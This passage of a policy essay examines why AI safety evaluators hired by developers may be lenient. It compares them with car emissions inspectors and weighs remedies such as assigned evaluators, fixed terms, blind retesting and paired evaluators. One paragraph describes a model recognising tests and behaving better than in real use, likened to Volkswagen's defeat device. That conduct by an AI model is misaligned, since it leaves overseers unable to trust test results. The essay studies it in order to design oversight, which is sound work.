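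Leniency is profitable for an AI evaluator, as for a garage, unless the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If officials detect 5% of lenient reports, the penalty for a $1.8 million gain must exceed $1.8 million ÷ 0.05, or $36 million. The table shows how the required penalty changes if detection improves or the developer is less inclined to punish bad news.

| Chance of detection | Renewal chance falls to 0.6 | Renewal chance falls to 0.8 | Renewal chance stays at 0.9 |
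|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $36 million | $12 million | None needed |
| 20% | $9 million | $3 million | None needed |
| 50% | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | None needed |

The risk of losing its reputation might deter a large evaluator from leniency. Suppose it has five clients like this one and would lose all of them if caught. Their expected renewals are worth 5 × 0.9 × $6 million, or $27 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of leniency is $1.35 million, less than the $1.8 million the evaluator gains. With seven clients, the expected cost rises to $1.89 million, more than it gains from a single lenient report.

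This supports a rule that Brundage and colleagues discuss, under which no client may provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. They add that auditors may find this limit hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor might need other kinds of client, such as banks that use AI, before it could risk offending a developer.

The example treats revenue as profit. If only a fifth of the fee is profit, the gain falls to $360,000 and the necessary fine to $7.2 million. The profit the evaluator would lose if other clients left shrinks in the same proportion, so the threat of losing them deters leniency no better than before.

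The drop from 0.9 to 0.6 is also a guess. Anthropic kept working with METR after METR criticised its risk report, which suggests that the drop is small for some developers. Many evaluators would report honestly even if they lost money by it, as some garages presumably do. But as the market grows, firms that please their clients will tend to win more of the work.

### Assigning evaluators and paying them

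The goal should be the last column of the table, where the evaluator loses nothing by being honest and the government needs no penalty. The surest way to achieve this is to have someone other than the developer assign the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them and match them to audits.

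Car inspection provides only indirect evidence for assigning customers to inspectors. In the game between two stations, assignment removes the gain from leniency, and pass rates in Chile rose when owners gained a choice of firm. But assigning owners to competing stations is untested. Duflo and colleagues (2013), whom Barahona and colleagues cite on misreporting by auditors of industrial plants, ran a more direct test in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some auditors were assigned to plants at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. They reported pollution more truthfully than auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid. The experiment changed all these things together, so it can't show which of them mattered most.

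The clearinghouse's one weak point is that developers would pay its fees voluntarily. If a developer can also leave after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse has a reason to please it, much as a garage has a reason to please drivers. Assignment through the clearinghouse should therefore be compulsory for any developer that needs an audit by law.

Pooling the fees is less useful on its own. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, with rules on who qualifies as an assessor. This would keep the developer from negotiating the price. But if the developer still chose its assessor, a lenient one would get more work, as lenient garages did in New York even though test prices were fixed.

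A pool does help pay for better work. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment, and sometimes get only days. A levy could pay for a longer test that no developer would choose to buy. Charging readers instead would probably fail, because published AI evaluations are even easier to copy than the ratings that rating agencies once sold to investors. The agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying arrived.

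### Fixed terms and limits on switching

If developers keep the right to choose, the law could give each evaluator a single term of, say, three years, with no renewal and no early dismissal. This would remove the $1.8 million loss in the example, because the evaluator would have no renewal to lose. Short and Toffel's review found that auditors with long client relationships tended to be more lenient, which gives fixed terms some support. The car studies don't test fixed terms directly.

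An evaluator takes months to learn how a developer's systems work, and a fixed term means losing that knowledge when the term ends. The evaluator may also hope for consultancy work or jobs with the developer afterwards, so the rule needs a waiting period before either. When there are very few qualified evaluators, forced rotation could replace a good one with a poor one. Five-year terms might be a better compromise at first.

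Limits on switching would partly serve the same purpose. A modest fee for changing evaluator would probably achieve little, as in the two-station game. Requiring a regulator's approval would be better, along with making the outgoing evaluator pass its unfinished findings to the regulator and its successor. The new evaluator should also have to explain any result that differs from its predecessor's, which a Californian station does not have to do when it passes a car that failed elsewhere. This approach is an extrapolation, since none of the inspection programmes studied here tried it.

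### Retesting a sample

Independent retesting has the best support from car inspection, where it is the main source of reliable evidence about leniency. An agency could repeat a random sample of AI evaluations without telling the evaluators which ones. If it repeated one in five and recognised leniency in half of the lenient ones it repeated, the chance of detecting a lenient evaluation would be 10%, and the penalty in the example would fall from $36 million to $18 million. Retesting would still need to be combined with assignment or fixed terms.

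AI models are easier to retest than cars because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team, whereas a car's emissions can change between tests. But repeating the measurements would not show whether the first evaluator measured everything correctly and then described the results too mildly, so the second team should also write its own conclusions from the same evidence before it reads the first report.

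The developer could also supply a safer version of the model for testing than the one it releases, much as a garage can test a donor car. Brundage and colleagues say that outside evaluators have little ability to tell when a model has changed. Providers sometimes substitute a weaker model without notice because their systems are overloaded, and an evaluator that can't detect this will not detect a deliberate swap either. Brundage and colleagues mention a tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint". An agency could use something similar to check that the released model is the one the evaluator tested.

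A model may recognise a test and behave better than it does in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers designed their cars to do this, but a model might learn to do it without anyone intending it. Retesting doesn't solve this problem, because a second honest evaluator with similar tests would see the same good behaviour. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's test results with records of what it does for real users, and the developer holds most of those records. A law that gives auditors access to a developer's materials should explicitly include these records.

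### What to publish

Publishing how often each AI evaluator gives a favourable report could help developers find a lenient one, just as publishing station scores could help owners of dirty cars find a lenient station. Publishing the reports themselves carries less of this risk, because readers can judge the reasoning, and an evaluator whose work looks careless may lose the credibility that developers are paying for.

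Some facts about each evaluation should be public even when the findings must stay secret. Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes don't disclose even who the evaluator was. New York's unreported aborted tests showed how much an inspector can gain by keeping a test out of the records. A public register could list every evaluation when it starts, with its scope, its fee and the evaluator's other links to the developer, so that readers would notice if a report never appeared.

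If evaluators published their full reports, a developer could train its next model on the test questions, so evaluators need to keep some questions private. Brundage and colleagues also warn that hostile press coverage could push evaluators to soften their conclusions or developers to hide problems. Sending the complete report to a regulator and publishing a shorter version would reduce both risks. The evidence from car inspection doesn't show how much the public version should include, because a smog certificate contains so little information.

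### One evaluator or several

A single evaluator for the whole country would have no rivals to undercut it, and the Chilean evidence gives some support for this arrangement for cars. But the smog test is mature. Engineers agree on what to measure, the law sets a limit and a machine gives the reading, so a single operator mainly has to carry out the test honestly.

AI evaluators are still working out what to test. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A lone evaluator might be honest and still miss a danger at every developer because it never thought to test for it. Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors for this reason, and because a single organisation could fail.

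Suppose an evaluator misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If a second evaluator uses unrelated methods and misses it just as often, both miss it only 9% of the time. If they use the same methods, the figure stays near 30%. Hiring more evaluators does not guarantee that their methods differ. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Evaluators that rely on similar models to grade results may therefore make the same mistakes, even if they have different owners and staff.

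Variety doesn't require the developer to choose the evaluator, however. A public body could keep several evaluators in business and assign two with different methods to each major model. The evaluators would compete to develop better tests, and the body could judge them by the dangers they find and by whether others can reproduce their results. This would cost roughly twice as much as a single evaluation. For models whose failure could do serious damage, the money is probably better spent on this than on a second year with the same evaluator. Once researchers agree on how to test for a particular danger, the body could assign that test to one evaluator and keep using pairs for dangers that researchers understand less well.
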